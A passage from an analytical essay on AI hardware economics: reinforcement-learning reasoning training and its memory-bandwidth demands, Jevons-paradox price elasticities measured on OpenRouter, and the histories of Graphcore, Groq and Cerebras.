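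*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) reports that R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7 percent. The model's responses also became longer, and it increasingly checked and corrected its earlier steps, although DeepSeek had rewarded only the final answer and the format.

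The model might have seen some of the test problems during pretraining. DeepSeek removed text that matched its test questions but admits it could not catch paraphrases. Such exposure is unlikely to explain much of the gain, because the pretrained model would have had the same advantage and scored only 15.6 percent. xAI also reported a score of 93.3 percent for Grok 3 (Think), using 64 attempts at each problem, on the 2025 exam, which had been released only a week earlier and was almost certainly new to the model.

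R1-Zero probably did the most to convince researchers outside the leading companies, because it showed that a simple, published recipe could produce a large gain. The leading companies needed less convincing. Alibaba and Google had already released reasoning models, and xAI and Anthropic released theirs so soon afterward that they must have started earlier. xAI surpassed R1-Zero's exam score within a month, reporting 95.8 percent on the same exam for a smaller model, and school competitions no longer separate the best models.

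R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek added further training stages to produce R1, whose release caused share prices to fall. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 79.2 percent for o1.

### Why generating text strains memory

Reinforcement learning made accelerators spend more of their time generating text. In pretraining, the text already exists, so a chip uses each weight it fetches for thousands of tokens. A model writing an attempt at a problem must finish each token before starting the next. For every token, the chip rereads the model's active weights and a cache of stored results from earlier tokens in the attempt. Speed then depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read data, and much of the chip's capacity for matrix arithmetic goes unused.

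Running many attempts together helps because they can share each reading of the weights, but each attempt has its own cache. For example, a server might read 20 trillion bytes a second, with 60 billion bytes of weights and a cache of 2.4 billion bytes per attempt.

| | One attempt | 100 attempts together |
|---|---|---|
| Data read for each new token per attempt | 62 billion bytes | 300 billion bytes in total |
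| Time | 3.1 milliseconds | 15 milliseconds |
| Tokens a second for each attempt | 320 | 67 |
| Tokens a second in total | 320 | 6,700 |

The server produces about 21 times as much text when it runs 100 attempts at once instead of one, but each attempt takes nearly five times as long. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) describes this conflict between total output and the speed of a single attempt. It is a problem in training because a few very long attempts can hold up everything else.

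*SortedRL* (2026) reports that generating attempts at problems takes up to 70 percent of the computing in reasoning-focused reinforcement learning when each attempt can run to 16,000 tokens. For a model with 32 billion parameters, one round of generation typically takes 15 to 20 minutes.

The chips also do less arithmetic per hour in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that they reach 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of these ranges, which are assumed rather than measured, a chip does about half as much arithmetic per hour in reinforcement learning.

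So the companies quickly adopted a method that suited their chips less well than pretraining did. A poor hardware match evidently doesn't stop adoption if the method runs on existing machines and the gain is large enough.

### How companies can rearrange their clusters

DeepSeek trained R1 by using the same GPUs for several jobs in sequence. The GPUs generated attempts at answers, scored them when scoring required another model, and then updated the weights. After each stage, the system moved models it no longer needed out of GPU memory to make room for the next stage. Checking answers with ordinary programs needed no GPU memory but could be slow, so DeepSeek ran those checks while the GPUs did other work.

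More recent systems often divide the chips into two groups, one to generate attempts and one to update the weights. *OrchestrRL* (2026) describes this arrangement as standard in the most advanced software. Engineers can choose hardware that suits each group's job and resize one group without changing the other.

However, this division leaves the training group idle throughout generation if it has to wait for every attempt to finish. *RolloutPipe* (2026) reduces the wait by sending the attempts at a question to the training group as soon as that question's set is complete. Another solution is to let the generating group start new attempts before it receives the latest weights. This keeps both groups busy, but the model then learns from attempts by a slightly older version of itself.

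The generating group can also combine different kinds of accelerator, as *Reshaping Rollout Workloads* describes. An owner might therefore keep older chips useful by moving them to generation, especially those with fast memory. That would support the long useful lives that the large companies assume in their accounts.

In principle, generation could also take place at several sites, because attempts do not depend on each other and the sites would mostly need to exchange finished text and new weights. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each, so a connection of 100 gigabits a second could send them to another site in about 54 seconds. That delay is acceptable if each round of generation takes many minutes, but it would be too long for dense training. OrchestrRL connects its two groups through one specially designed network, so it shows that the work can be divided between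 clusters but not that it runs well across distant sites.

If companies keep generating this much text, they have a reason to buy chips with more memory bandwidth per unit of arithmetic. Future data centers could then be somewhat better suited to a brain-like method that changes its weights after every experience, since memory bandwidth would limit its speed too.

### The share of training compute

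Reasoning training, including reinforcement learning, took about 5 percent of the total computing for R1, not counting earlier experiments with smaller models. DeepSeek reports 147,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, R1 and the training data created between them, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. Pretraining and the other stages of DeepSeek-V3 had taken 2.788 million GPU-hours.

The share has since been much higher in at least one case. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing agency's blog post, reports that the coding company Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model, which puts the share above 50 percent. The post claims that the same is now true of frontier labs generally and cites R1 as a sign of the shift, but R1's 5 percent hardly supports this. In the few models with usable figures, the share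 appears to have ranged from about 5 percent to more than half, and to have risen between 2025 and 2026.

Other evidence points the same way but doesn't give a share. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so its progress for 18 months came from later stages of training. But OpenAI continued pretraining during that period. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, notes that GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pretraining as its predecessor before OpenAI quietly retired it. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Scale AI, which supplies training data to large AI companies, describes its own work as mostly reinforcement learning. This is evidence of what its customers order, but not of how they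 use their chips.

Percentages like these also depend on whether they measure arithmetic or machine time. If pretraining and reinforcement learning need the same number of operations, reinforcement learning accounts for 50 percent of the arithmetic. But if chips do half as many operations per hour during reinforcement learning, it accounts for 67 percent of the machine time. Machine time matters more to an owner deciding how many accelerators to buy.

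Reasoning-focused reinforcement learning can use a great deal of computing power. With 16 attempts per question of up to 32,768 tokens each, DeepSeek's model could generate over 500,000 tokens and receive only 16 right-or-wrong scores, whereas pretraining gives a model a correction at every token. This inefficiency is expensive for the companies, but it also gives them a use for almost any number of machines.

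### Methods that complement capital and methods that displace it

A new method complements existing capital if it raises what the owner can earn from machines already in place, and displaces that capital if it lowers those earnings. In the earlier example, competition from cheaper machines cut the owner's earnings above avoidable cost from $6 a unit to $1. If new training instead made each unit worth $4 more to customers, those earnings would rise from $6 to $10.

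The same method can do both. The oxygen furnace displaced the open hearth but complemented the blast furnaces that supplied it with molten iron.

Reasoning-focused reinforcement learning complemented nearly everything the AI companies owned. It ran on the same accelerators and needed a pretrained transformer as its starting point. Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models already had substantial potential for complex reasoning, which reinforcement learning brought out. The models that companies had already paid to pretrain therefore became more valuable, and a newcomer without a good model had to train one or use someone else's.

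The method also gave owners a new reason to use more compute after training. OpenAI found that o1 became more accurate when it spent longer on a problem. Its AIME score rose from 74 percent with one attempt per problem to 93 percent when another model chose the best of 1,000 attempts. Few customers would pay for 1,000 attempts, but generating even a few times as much text per answer greatly increases a data center's work. The capacity shortage that Microsoft described in 2026 is consistent with this explanation, although demand also grew for many other reasons.

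A first trial also took little compute. Training R1-Zero and R1 took a total of about 12 days on 512 GPUs. A company could try the method without interrupting its main work, writing off a data center, or getting approval to buy new chips.

The five months count against the explanation that attachment to past work slows change. Executives and engineers had built careers on scaling up pretraining, but this seems to have delayed them very little in moving to a different kind of training once OpenAI showed better results. However, they did not have to give up much, since pretraining remained useful and backpropagation still calculated how the weights should change.

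We can learn much less from this case about a brain-like method that made accelerators or pretrained models redundant. If reasoning had required a new chip, developing and installing it would probably have taken longer than reasoning took to spread from OpenAI to Anthropic. Google took 15 months to get its first TPU from the start of design into its data centers, which was unusually fast but still nearly three times as long as that spread. Data center owners would also have had to weigh the new method against the income from their existing machines, which none of them had to do in 2024.

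## DeepSeek, January 2025: whether efficiency cuts demand for compute

DeepSeek's R1 showed other developers how to train a reasoning model, but investors cared more about what it implied for chips. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's share price fell almost 17 percent, erasing nearly $600 billion of market value (Kahn, 2025, *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*). NBC DFW called it the biggest such loss for an American company. Shares of Dell, Oracle and Super Micro Computer, which rely on Nvidia's chips, each fell by at least 8.7 percent.

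Investors had reason to worry that the owners of large data centers had ordered more chips than good models would need. DeepSeek had trained V3, the model underlying R1, for about $5.6 million at chip rental prices. It was also selling R1 cheaply. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a study of AI prices, lists R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens and OpenAI's o1 at $15.

Satya Nadella drew the opposite conclusion on the same day. "Jevons paradox strikes again!" he wrote in a post quoted by Fortune, predicting that the use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient. Analysts at Bank of America made a similar argument a day later. Nadella had a stake in this prediction, because Microsoft was spending heavily on data centers and renting out the capacity. Whether he was right depends on how customers respond to lower prices, which economists have since tried to measure.

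### What the large buyers did

The largest buyers of AI chips did not cut back. Alphabet raised its planned capital expenditure for 2025 from about $85 billion to between $91 billion and $93 billion, according to a summary of its third-quarter results by the software company VectorShift. Alphabet's plan for 2026 is more than twice as large, and the combined quarterly spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta has nearly doubled in a year.

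They were still short of capacity. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in mid-2026 that the company could not meet all its demand that year and probably would not in 2027 either, as quoted by the investor Tunguz in *There's not enough AI*.

Investors who expected that the buyers would soon need fewer chips were therefore wrong. Nadella's explanation could also be wrong, since spending might have risen for reasons unrelated to efficiency.

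### Jevons's argument about coal

In 1865, the English economist William Stanley Jevons worried that Britain would run out of coal. He observed that coal consumption had soared after steam engines became more efficient. James Watt's engine needed less coal for a given task, which made steam power cheap enough to use for many more tasks.

Jevons concluded that efficiency would exhaust the coal sooner and that Britain would shrink to its "former littleness", as The Economist recounts in *Tech tycoons have got the economics of AI wrong*. Economists now use the term Jevons paradox for any case in which using a resource more efficiently raises total use of it. Efficiency does not always have this effect; for example, a household that buys a refrigerator using half as much electricity will not usually buy two more.

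### The arithmetic

The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to price. An elasticity of 0.7 means that a 1 percent fall in price raises use by about 0.7 percent. Economists often write elasticity as a negative number because use rises as price falls, but only its size matters here.

Suppose efficiency rises by a factor k, so that a chip produces k times as much AI output as before. If competition passes on the whole saving, the price of a unit falls to 1/k of what it was. With an elasticity of e, customers then use k^e times as much output. Each unit needs only 1/k as much compute, so total compute changes by

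k^e / k = k^(e − 1)

The paradox therefore occurs when e is above 1. The table shows the results for a tenfold gain in efficiency. The last column assumes instead that companies keep all their chips running and cannot add or remove any, so output rises exactly tenfold and the price falls until customers buy all of it.

| Elasticity | Output customers use | Compute needed | Revenue if the number of chips is fixed |
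|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 times as much | Half as much | 37% of the old revenue |
| 1 | 10 times as much | No change | No change |
| 1.3 | 20 times as much | Twice as much | 170% of the old revenue |

Investors in January 2025 feared something like the top row. That outcome would hurt owners more in the short run than in the long run, because they would initially have twice as many chips as they needed and have to cut prices sharply to keep them in use.

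The formula also assumes that sellers pass the full efficiency gain on to customers through lower prices. If sellers keep part of it as profit, demand grows less. For example, if efficiency rises tenfold but the price falls only to a fifth, an elasticity of 1.3 means that use rises about 8.1-fold. Demand for compute then falls by 19 percent, whereas the formula predicts that it doubles.

Prices do not always track costs. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of the cheapest version of its GPT-5.6 model by 80 percent, three weeks after launch. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) attributes the cuts to more efficient systems but also mentions pressure from cheap Chinese models. OpenAI said that rewriting low-level code had helped reduce the cost of serving the model by 20 percent. Other improvements must have contributed, but competition probably explains part of such a large price cut.

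### Elasticities measured on OpenRouter

The most careful estimates come from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025). They studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models through one interface. They also checked many of their findings on other topics against data from Microsoft's Azure cloud.

Comparing the prices of different models is misleading, because a better model usually costs more and attracts more customers. The researchers instead compared companies that host the same model at different prices, which is possible when a model's weights are published. Differences in use are then more likely to reflect the price. The researchers had 32,539 daily records of how many tokens a host processed with a model, and adjusted for each host's speed, its delay before answering and the longest prompt it accepted.

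| What the comparison holds constant | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| The date | 0.55 |
| The date and the model | 1.08 |
| Each model's demand on each day, and each host's usual level for that model | 1.11 |

The last estimate is the most reliable of the three, and it is just above the point where the paradox starts. But its 95 percent range runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, so a tenfold gain in efficiency could mean anything from half as much compute to three times as much.

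The figure of 1.11 is also too high for the market as a whole, because it includes customers who switch hosts without using more tokens. Suppose two hosts each process 100 tokens. If one lowers its price by 10 percent and takes 11 tokens from the other, its own elasticity is about 1.1, but total use is still 200 tokens. OpenRouter also lets customers leave the choice of host to its software, which favors low prices, so part of the measured response comes from the software rather than from customers' decisions.

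Demirer and colleagues conclude that the paradox is unlikely to hold in the short run. They leave open whether it holds in the longer run, because a company may take a year or more to decide how to use AI and build it into its products. One of the four researchers had a post at Amazon and two worked at Microsoft, but loyalty to an employer is unlikely to explain the result, because both companies would gain if efficiency raised demand.

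*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports a much lower figure. Across models, a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, an elasticity of about 0.06. But this compares models of very different quality. An IBM model that cost less than 4 cents per million tokens had very little use, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at almost $2, was among the most popular. The study did not try to separate the effects of price and quality, so its estimate is weak evidence of how use would change if the same model became cheaper.

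In a New York University student thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) tried to correct for quality in another way. Individual models' prices hardly ever changed, so Lisk grouped each company's models into flagship, balanced and value products and followed 20 such products for 27 weeks. He used the number and quality of competing products to isolate price changes that did not come from changes in demand.

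The average elasticity was 0.78. Lisk had to assume how many potential customers were using something other than these products, so he set the whole market at twice the use he could observe. When he set it at 1.5 times observed use, the elasticity rose to 1.10, so the assumption determines whether the estimate is above or below 1. Lisk's other main result was more stable. When a product's price changed, customers switched about 15 times as readily between two open models, or between two closed ones, as between an open and a closed one.

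### A 90 percent discount

A large price cut in 2026 gives a more direct test. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes the period from July 27 to August 14, when two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, were on sale. For most of that time, Terra cost 60 percent less and Luna 90 percent less. A third version, Sol, stayed at full price.

| | Price during most of the sale | Daily tokens | Implied elasticity |
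|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | 40% of the old price | 5.6 times as many | 1.9 |
| Luna | 10% of the old price | 13.8 times as many | 1.1 |
| Sol | Unchanged | 1.1 times as many | None |

These elasticities, calculated from OpenRouter's figures, are both above 1, and customers spent more on the discounted models than before. But most of the new business came from other models. Terra and Luna's share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose by 7.1 percentage points, while rival companies' share fell by 5.3 points and that of OpenAI's other models fell by 1.9. This shows that developers readily switch models to save money, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they use more AI in total.

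The growth also had causes other than price. All three models had launched only on July 9, so some customers were still discovering them. Prices doubled when OpenRouter's part of the discount ended, yet over the next six days Terra and Luna processed 38 percent more tokens a day than their average during the sale. Some customers had probably tried the models because of the discount and kept using them because they liked them.

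These studies suggest that the short-run elasticity for the whole market is probably below 1. The best estimates for single hosts or products are around 1, and all of them include customers who switch from a competitor. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) claims that the paradox holds for AI, but its evidence comes from halving the price in a simulated market, so it doesn't show how real customers behave.

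All this evidence concerns the use of finished models. DeepSeek alarmed investors because it made training cheaper, which may affect demand for compute differently. A company competing to have the best model can spend the savings on a bigger training run, so its demand for compute depends on how much it expects to earn from a better model. None of these studies measured that.

### Falling prices and rising use

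The growth of AI use looks at first like strong evidence for the paradox. Rogelberg (2026), in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*, cites an index showing that token prices have fallen by more than 90 percent since 2023, while spending on language models doubled between late 2025 and June 2026. The consulting firm Bain found that between December 2024 and December 2025, token costs halved and token consumption grew by 450 percent.

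If the lower price had caused all of that growth, the elasticity would be about 2.5, far above the estimates from OpenRouter. With an elasticity of 1.11, halving the price would only have raised use to about 2.2 times its earlier level, so something else must have multiplied use by another 2.5. Bain's analysts point out that customers keep moving to better models and that AI agents use more tokens per request as they take on harder tasks.

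Prices also fell much less for the best models than for the cheap ones. Du finds that token prices fell 600-fold between GPT-3 in 2020 and one of Google's cheap models in 2025. Prices halved about every 1.1 years for models below $0.50 per million tokens but showed no clear trend for the most expensive models. Tunguz reports that some flagship prices have since risen, with Anthropic launching Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 at twice the price of Claude Opus 5. Customers who pay more per token for a better model are not responding to a lower price.

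Demirer and colleagues found the same preference for quality in 2025. The price of GPT-4-level performance had fallen about a thousandfold in two years, but the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant because they used the savings to upgrade to more capable models. The model used for the typical token scored 0.30 on an index of model ability in January and 0.44 by the end of the year.

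One could count this as a form of the paradox, because efficiency made the better models affordable. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, so on this measure AI has become cheaper even where the price per token has not. But the better models can do work that the old ones could not do at any price. Jevons's argument does not cover the growth that comes from this new work, and no study has measured how large it is.

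Token counts are also hard to interpret. Google processed 980 trillion tokens a month in the summer of 2025 and over 1.3 quadrillion that autumn, but The Decoder argues that such totals mostly measure computing effort rather than how much people use AI. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. If the price of a token falls by 90 percent and each answer takes ten times as many tokens, the customer pays the same for an answer as before, so cheaper answers can't explain the rise in compute use.

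The capacity shortage makes the evidence from total spending even harder to interpret. While customers are waiting for chips, an owner who makes a model more efficient can rent out the freed capacity at once, whatever the elasticity. An elasticity below 1 would leave chips idle only after the waiting customers had been served. Chip orders that rose throughout 2025 and 2026 are therefore compatible with either view of the paradox.

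### Very large gains in efficiency

Brains do a great deal with very little power, so a brain-like method might raise efficiency by a factor of a thousand or more. A thousandfold gain would cut demand for compute to about an eighth of its previous level if the elasticity were 0.7, but raise it about eightfold if the elasticity were 1.3. Both estimates are very uncertain because the price changes in the OpenRouter studies were far smaller, and elasticity may change as the price approaches zero.

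Demand for compute would probably fall if efficiency gains made tokens cheaper but employees still had to check the results. Suppose a task takes $1 of tokens and $10 of an employee's time to check the result. If tokens become ten times cheaper, the cost of the task drops from $11 to $10.10, or 8 percent. A further tenfold fall saves only another 9 cents. Cheaper tokens would then do little to increase use until AI could also do the checking.

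Company budgets could also limit demand. Rogelberg reports that Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and then limited spending to $1,500 a month per employee. A customer who always spends up to a fixed limit has an elasticity of 1, because they buy ten times as many tokens when the price falls tenfold. Such customers would need the same number of chips after any gain in efficiency.

Total use can still grow enormously. Fortune (2026), citing China's National Data Administration, reports that the country processed 100 billion tokens a day at the start of 2024 and 140 trillion by March 2026, a 1,400-fold increase. But that growth started from a low base of about 70 tokens per person per day and reached about 100,000. Another thousandfold increase would mean 100 million tokens per person per day, far more than anyone could read, so almost all of them would have to come from AI agents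 working without close supervision.

Demand would also need time to catch up with a new algorithm, which could improve efficiency a thousandfold within weeks. Use would take about four years to grow that much, even if it kept growing at the 5.5-fold annual rate Bain found for 2025. By then, many of today's accelerators would be close to the end of their useful lives, and in the meantime their owners would have had far more of them than they needed.

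### Whether the new method runs on the old chips

DeepSeek's models ran on Nvidia GPUs, so anyone who owned GPUs could benefit from the efficiency that frightened Nvidia's investors. Du attributes almost all of the fall in token prices to software and model design rather than better chips. Du's method is rough, but such gains clearly make existing machines more productive, and their owners then need only enough extra demand to keep the machines in use.

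A method that needed different chips would not protect the existing ones in the same way. Jevons wrote about coal, which Watt's engine burned just as older steam engines had. Coal owners could sell more coal, while owners of the older engines had machines that cost more to run than their competitors' did. Accelerators are like the coal if a new method runs on them, but like the older engines if it does not. Electricity and grid connections would be like the coal in both cases.

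Strong demand would then help the owners of old accelerators much less. Even if demand grew twentyfold, the price would settle near the full cost of the new machines once suppliers could make enough of them, as in the earlier example. The old machines would earn more only while the new ones were scarce.

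## Graphcore, Groq and Cerebras: companies that bet on different chips

In 2016, three start-ups began designing AI chips that differed greatly from the GPU. Graphcore, a British company, ran short of money and sold itself to the Japanese investment group SoftBank in 2024. Nvidia agreed in 2025 to pay about $17 billion to license Groq's technology and hire its leaders. Cerebras went public in 2026, after OpenAI promised it more than $20 billion of business. All three started before the transformer, now the dominant method, existed, so their history shows how buyers treat hardware that wasn't designed for it.

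### Memory on the chip

A GPU keeps most of a model in separate memory beside the processor and spends much of its time fetching numbers from that memory. Graphcore, Groq and Cerebras all tried to avoid this delay by putting more memory on the chip itself. This memory, called SRAM, is very fast but takes up a lot of space.

Graphcore's second chip, released in 2020, had 1,472 small cores, each of which had its own memory and could run its own program. A GPU works best when it applies the same operation to many numbers at once. Graphcore's founders, Nigel Toon and Simon Knowles, expected AI to need more irregular calculations, such as those on the bonds in a molecule or on networks where most weights are zero.

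Jonathan Ross, who had worked on Google's first TPU, founded Groq. Most processors determine what to fetch next while a program is running, so the same job can take longer on some runs than others. Groq's compiler schedules every movement of data in advance. TechRepublic's *Nvidia Licenses Groq AI Inference Technology in $20B Deal* describes the result as predictable performance with very little delay, which suits a service that has to answer one user quickly.

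Cerebras made the biggest physical change. A chip factory normally prints many chips on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and cuts them apart. Cerebras uses the whole wafer as one chip, because signals travel much faster within a chip than between chips. A wafer that size always has flaws, so the chip has spare cores and sends data around the broken ones. Cerebras (2026) says in its prospectus that the third version of the chip has 900,000 cores and is 58 times as large as Nvidia's B200 chip. At first, the company sold its machines mainly for training neural networks and for scientific computing.

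Large language models are hard to fit on any of the three designs because their weights take up so much memory. The table shows how many chips it would take just to hold the weights of DeepSeek-V3, which occupy about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight.

| Chip | Memory | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Groq, first chip | 0.23 gigabytes, on the chip | 2,918 |
| Graphcore, second chip | 0.9 gigabytes, on the chip | 746 |
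| Cerebras, third chip | 44 gigabytes, on the chip | 16 |
| Nvidia B200 | 192 gigabytes, beside the processor | 4 |

*More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired computing, points out that even chips designed to avoid the memory problem need outside memory or many linked units. But using thousands of chips is less wasteful than it sounds if they work like an assembly line, with each group handling a different user's token at the same time.

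In return, the chips can read a model's weights extremely fast. Cerebras says its chip has 2,625 times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B200 package, but it claims to answer only up to 15 times as fast as leading GPU systems. The speedup is smaller because once memory is no longer the bottleneck, arithmetic and communication between chips limit the speed. A model can also be split across several GPUs, which combines their bandwidth.

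### Graphcore, 2016–2024

Graphcore raised about $700 million, and at the end of 2020 its investors valued it at about $2.8 billion. Microsoft invested in the company and began offering its chips to cloud customers in 2019, but never became a large buyer. In 2022 Graphcore had revenue of $2.7 million and lost about $205 million before tax, which was about 29% of all the money it had ever raised.

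SoftBank bought Graphcore in July 2024. It did not disclose the price, but press reports put it at around $600 million, less than Graphcore had raised from investors. Graphcore still designs chips as a SoftBank subsidiary. In October 2025 it announced plans to spend up to £1 billion over ten years on an engineering center in India.

Knowles argued at a chip conference in 2021 that adding 40 gigabytes of the fast memory Nvidia places beside its processors would roughly triple the cost of a packaged chip. So Graphcore instead used cheaper, slower memory in the server for whatever did not fit on the chip. This was a reasonable bet while most networks were small, but it became a worse one as language models grew.

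Nvidia also improved its chips quickly. Graphcore's second chip came out two months after Nvidia's A100, and its third came out in March 2022, the month Nvidia announced the H100. Graphcore said the third chip was up to 40 percent faster than the second. Nvidia said the H100 could train the largest language models up to nine times as fast as the A100. Both figures are the sellers' own best cases, but a customer choosing a machine for training had little reason to rewrite its software for Graphcore.

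### Groq, 2016–2025

Groq did no better for most of its history. Its revenue in 2023 was reportedly $3.4 million, and Ross has said that the company nearly failed many times and may have started a little too early. It then ran open language models on its chips and let the public try them in early 2024. The speed of the answers attracted a great deal of attention. Groq raised $640 million that August and another $750 million in September 2025, at a valuation of $6.9 billion. Press reports that year put its projected 2025 revenue at about $500 million.

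On December 24, 2025, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired Ross, along with Groq's president and other employees. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia to license technology from inference chip startup Groq* (2025) quotes a Groq investor who valued the deal at $20 billion, and explains that such deals avoid the antitrust scrutiny acquisitions often attract. Nvidia's filing gives a lower figure, with $13 billion paid at closing and another $4 billion due within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026).

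Nvidia recorded only $2.5 billion of this as the value of developed technology. It recorded $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part of a price that a buyer cannot assign to any specific asset. Under accounting rules, goodwill includes the value of experienced staff and whatever the buyer expects to gain by combining the two businesses.

Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* (2026) calls Nvidia's deal with Groq defensive. The price was about 34 times Groq's projected revenue for the year, but only about seven weeks of Nvidia's profit. This is consistent with Gilbert and Newbery's argument that an incumbent will pay more for an invention than an entrant would, to keep its market. However, the licence is not exclusive, so Groq can sell the same technology to Nvidia's rivals, which a company that only wanted to block competitors would have tried to prevent. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Reaches Technology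 Licensing Deal With Startup Groq* (2025) reports that Nvidia will build the design into future products, so it seems to have wanted the chip as well.

Groq continues as an independent company with a new chief executive, but it has lost the people who designed its chip.

### Cerebras, 2016–2026

In Cerebras's prospectus, the founders describe the years after their first system, delivered in 2020, under the heading "The Wrong Time". A few customers in supercomputing and the life sciences bought machines, but GPUs were not yet a bottleneck for most people, and Cerebras's revenue in 2022 was only $24.6 million. Later figures support the explanation that the company was too early, although this is a flattering reason for poor sales and a prospectus is meant to sell shares.

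Cerebras's revenue rose to $78.7 million in 2023, $290.3 million in 2024 and $510 million in 2025. Most of it came from two related organizations in the United Arab Emirates. The technology group G42 accounted for 85 percent in 2024, and G42 and a university, MBZUAI, together accounted for 86 percent in 2025. All other customers brought in no more than $44 million in 2024 and $71 million in 2025. Cerebras reported a profit of $237.8 million for 2025, but this came from a change in the accounting value of a contract. Its operations lost $146 million.

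Sacra's *OpenAI's side chip* (2026) reports that Cerebras abandoned its first attempt to go public in October 2025, amid regulatory scrutiny and concern about its dependence on G42. Two months later it signed the contract with OpenAI for 750 megawatts of computing capacity over several years. At its 2025 rate of sales, Cerebras would have needed almost 40 years to earn $20 billion.

OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion at 6 percent interest to help it build the capacity. OpenAI can end part or all of the contract if Cerebras delivers late, and Cerebras may then have to repay the loan at once. The contract also bars Cerebras from selling certain products to some of OpenAI's competitors.

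Cerebras went public in May 2026 at $185 a share. In August, it told investors that the offering had raised $6.4 billion (Cerebras, 2026). By then, OpenAI was using Cerebras machines to run GPT-5.6 Sol at 750 tokens a second.

Cerebras has continued to grow since then. *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026) reports adjusted revenue of $230.9 million for the third quarter of 2026, up 70 percent from a year earlier, and a new agreement with Microsoft. Amazon and Oracle had already signed agreements. But the total value of Cerebras's contracts rose only from about $25 billion to $26 billion in the quarter, and much of that is for OpenAI, so the agreements with other companies are probably small.

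Cerebras also gives large customers warrants, which are rights to buy its shares at a fixed price. Amazon can earn warrants for up to 2.7 million shares at $100 each if it buys enough. At the offering price, they would be worth about $229 million. Cerebras deducts the cost of warrants from its reported revenue, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) puts the deduction at $36.4 million for the third quarter. This amounts to a company-wide discount of about 15 percent, so the sales figures somewhat overstate demand for the chip at full price.

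### Why the outcomes differed

Memory capacity alone cannot explain why Graphcore failed, since Groq's chip had only a quarter as much memory. Graphcore mainly sold machines, often for training, where customers compare the total work they get per dollar and Nvidia frequently releases new chips. Groq competed on response speed, and its first chip could still generate text for a single user faster than much newer GPUs, even though it used an old manufacturing process and was several years old by 2024. Nvidia's rapid releases hurt start-ups most when they competed on what GPUs already did well.

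Selling answers instead of chips also removed most of the software problem. A customer who buys an unfamiliar chip has to adapt its programs, train its engineers and hope that the supplier survives, while one who buys tokens over the internet only has to send its requests to a different address. Cerebras started selling this way in August 2024. Its engineers still have to write software for the chip, but only once for each model instead of once for each customer. Cloud and other services grew from 27 percent of its revenue in 2024 to 67 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

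This should make it easier to introduce unusual hardware for a brain-like method too. If the method gave good answers, most customers would not need to know what machine produced them.

Access to capital determined which companies were still in business when demand arrived. Cerebras spent $224 million on research, sales and administration in 2024, about five times what it earned from customers other than G42. Without G42, it would have had to raise much more from investors in 2023 and 2024, when Graphcore was failing to raise enough. Cerebras made a loss in 2024, but its operations still generated $452 million in cash, partly because customers paid in advance. Having a rich early customer probably mattered as much to its survival as any advantage its chip had over Graphcore's.

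Getting a new kind of chip accepted cost far more than designing one. Cerebras had accumulated losses of $905 million by the end of 2025, after three versions of its chip. That is more than ten times Hooker's highest estimate for developing a single chip.

Timing helped both survivors. Reasoning models and coding agents write thousands of tokens while a user waits, and the speed of producing them one after another depends on memory bandwidth, which these chips have in abundance. The designers had correctly expected the movement of data to limit AI, but in 2016 they could hardly have planned for the applications that made customers pay for speed, which came years later.

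The shortage of GPUs also helped Cerebras, which does not use the separate fast memory, the advanced packaging or the newest manufacturing process, all of which are scarce. Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, told analysts in November that long waits for GPUs create an opening for its hardware. Under the replacement rule, we expect large companies to be most open to unusual machines while they are expanding, and a shortage makes them even more open.

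These chips can also work alongside ordinary accelerators instead of replacing them. Cerebras and the chipmaker AMD have developed a system in which ordinary accelerators process the customer's prompt and Cerebras chips generate the answer. Processing a prompt suits ordinary accelerators because it involves thousands of tokens at once. Cerebras says this arrangement lets its systems produce up to five times as much text, and it expects to offer the same benefit through Amazon's cloud in early 2027. Such systems would make ordinary accelerators more useful, so their owners would have less reason to resist the new chips.

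Cerebras warns that installing the new machines is often slow and expensive because many of the data centers it rents need extensive refitting, including liquid cooling.

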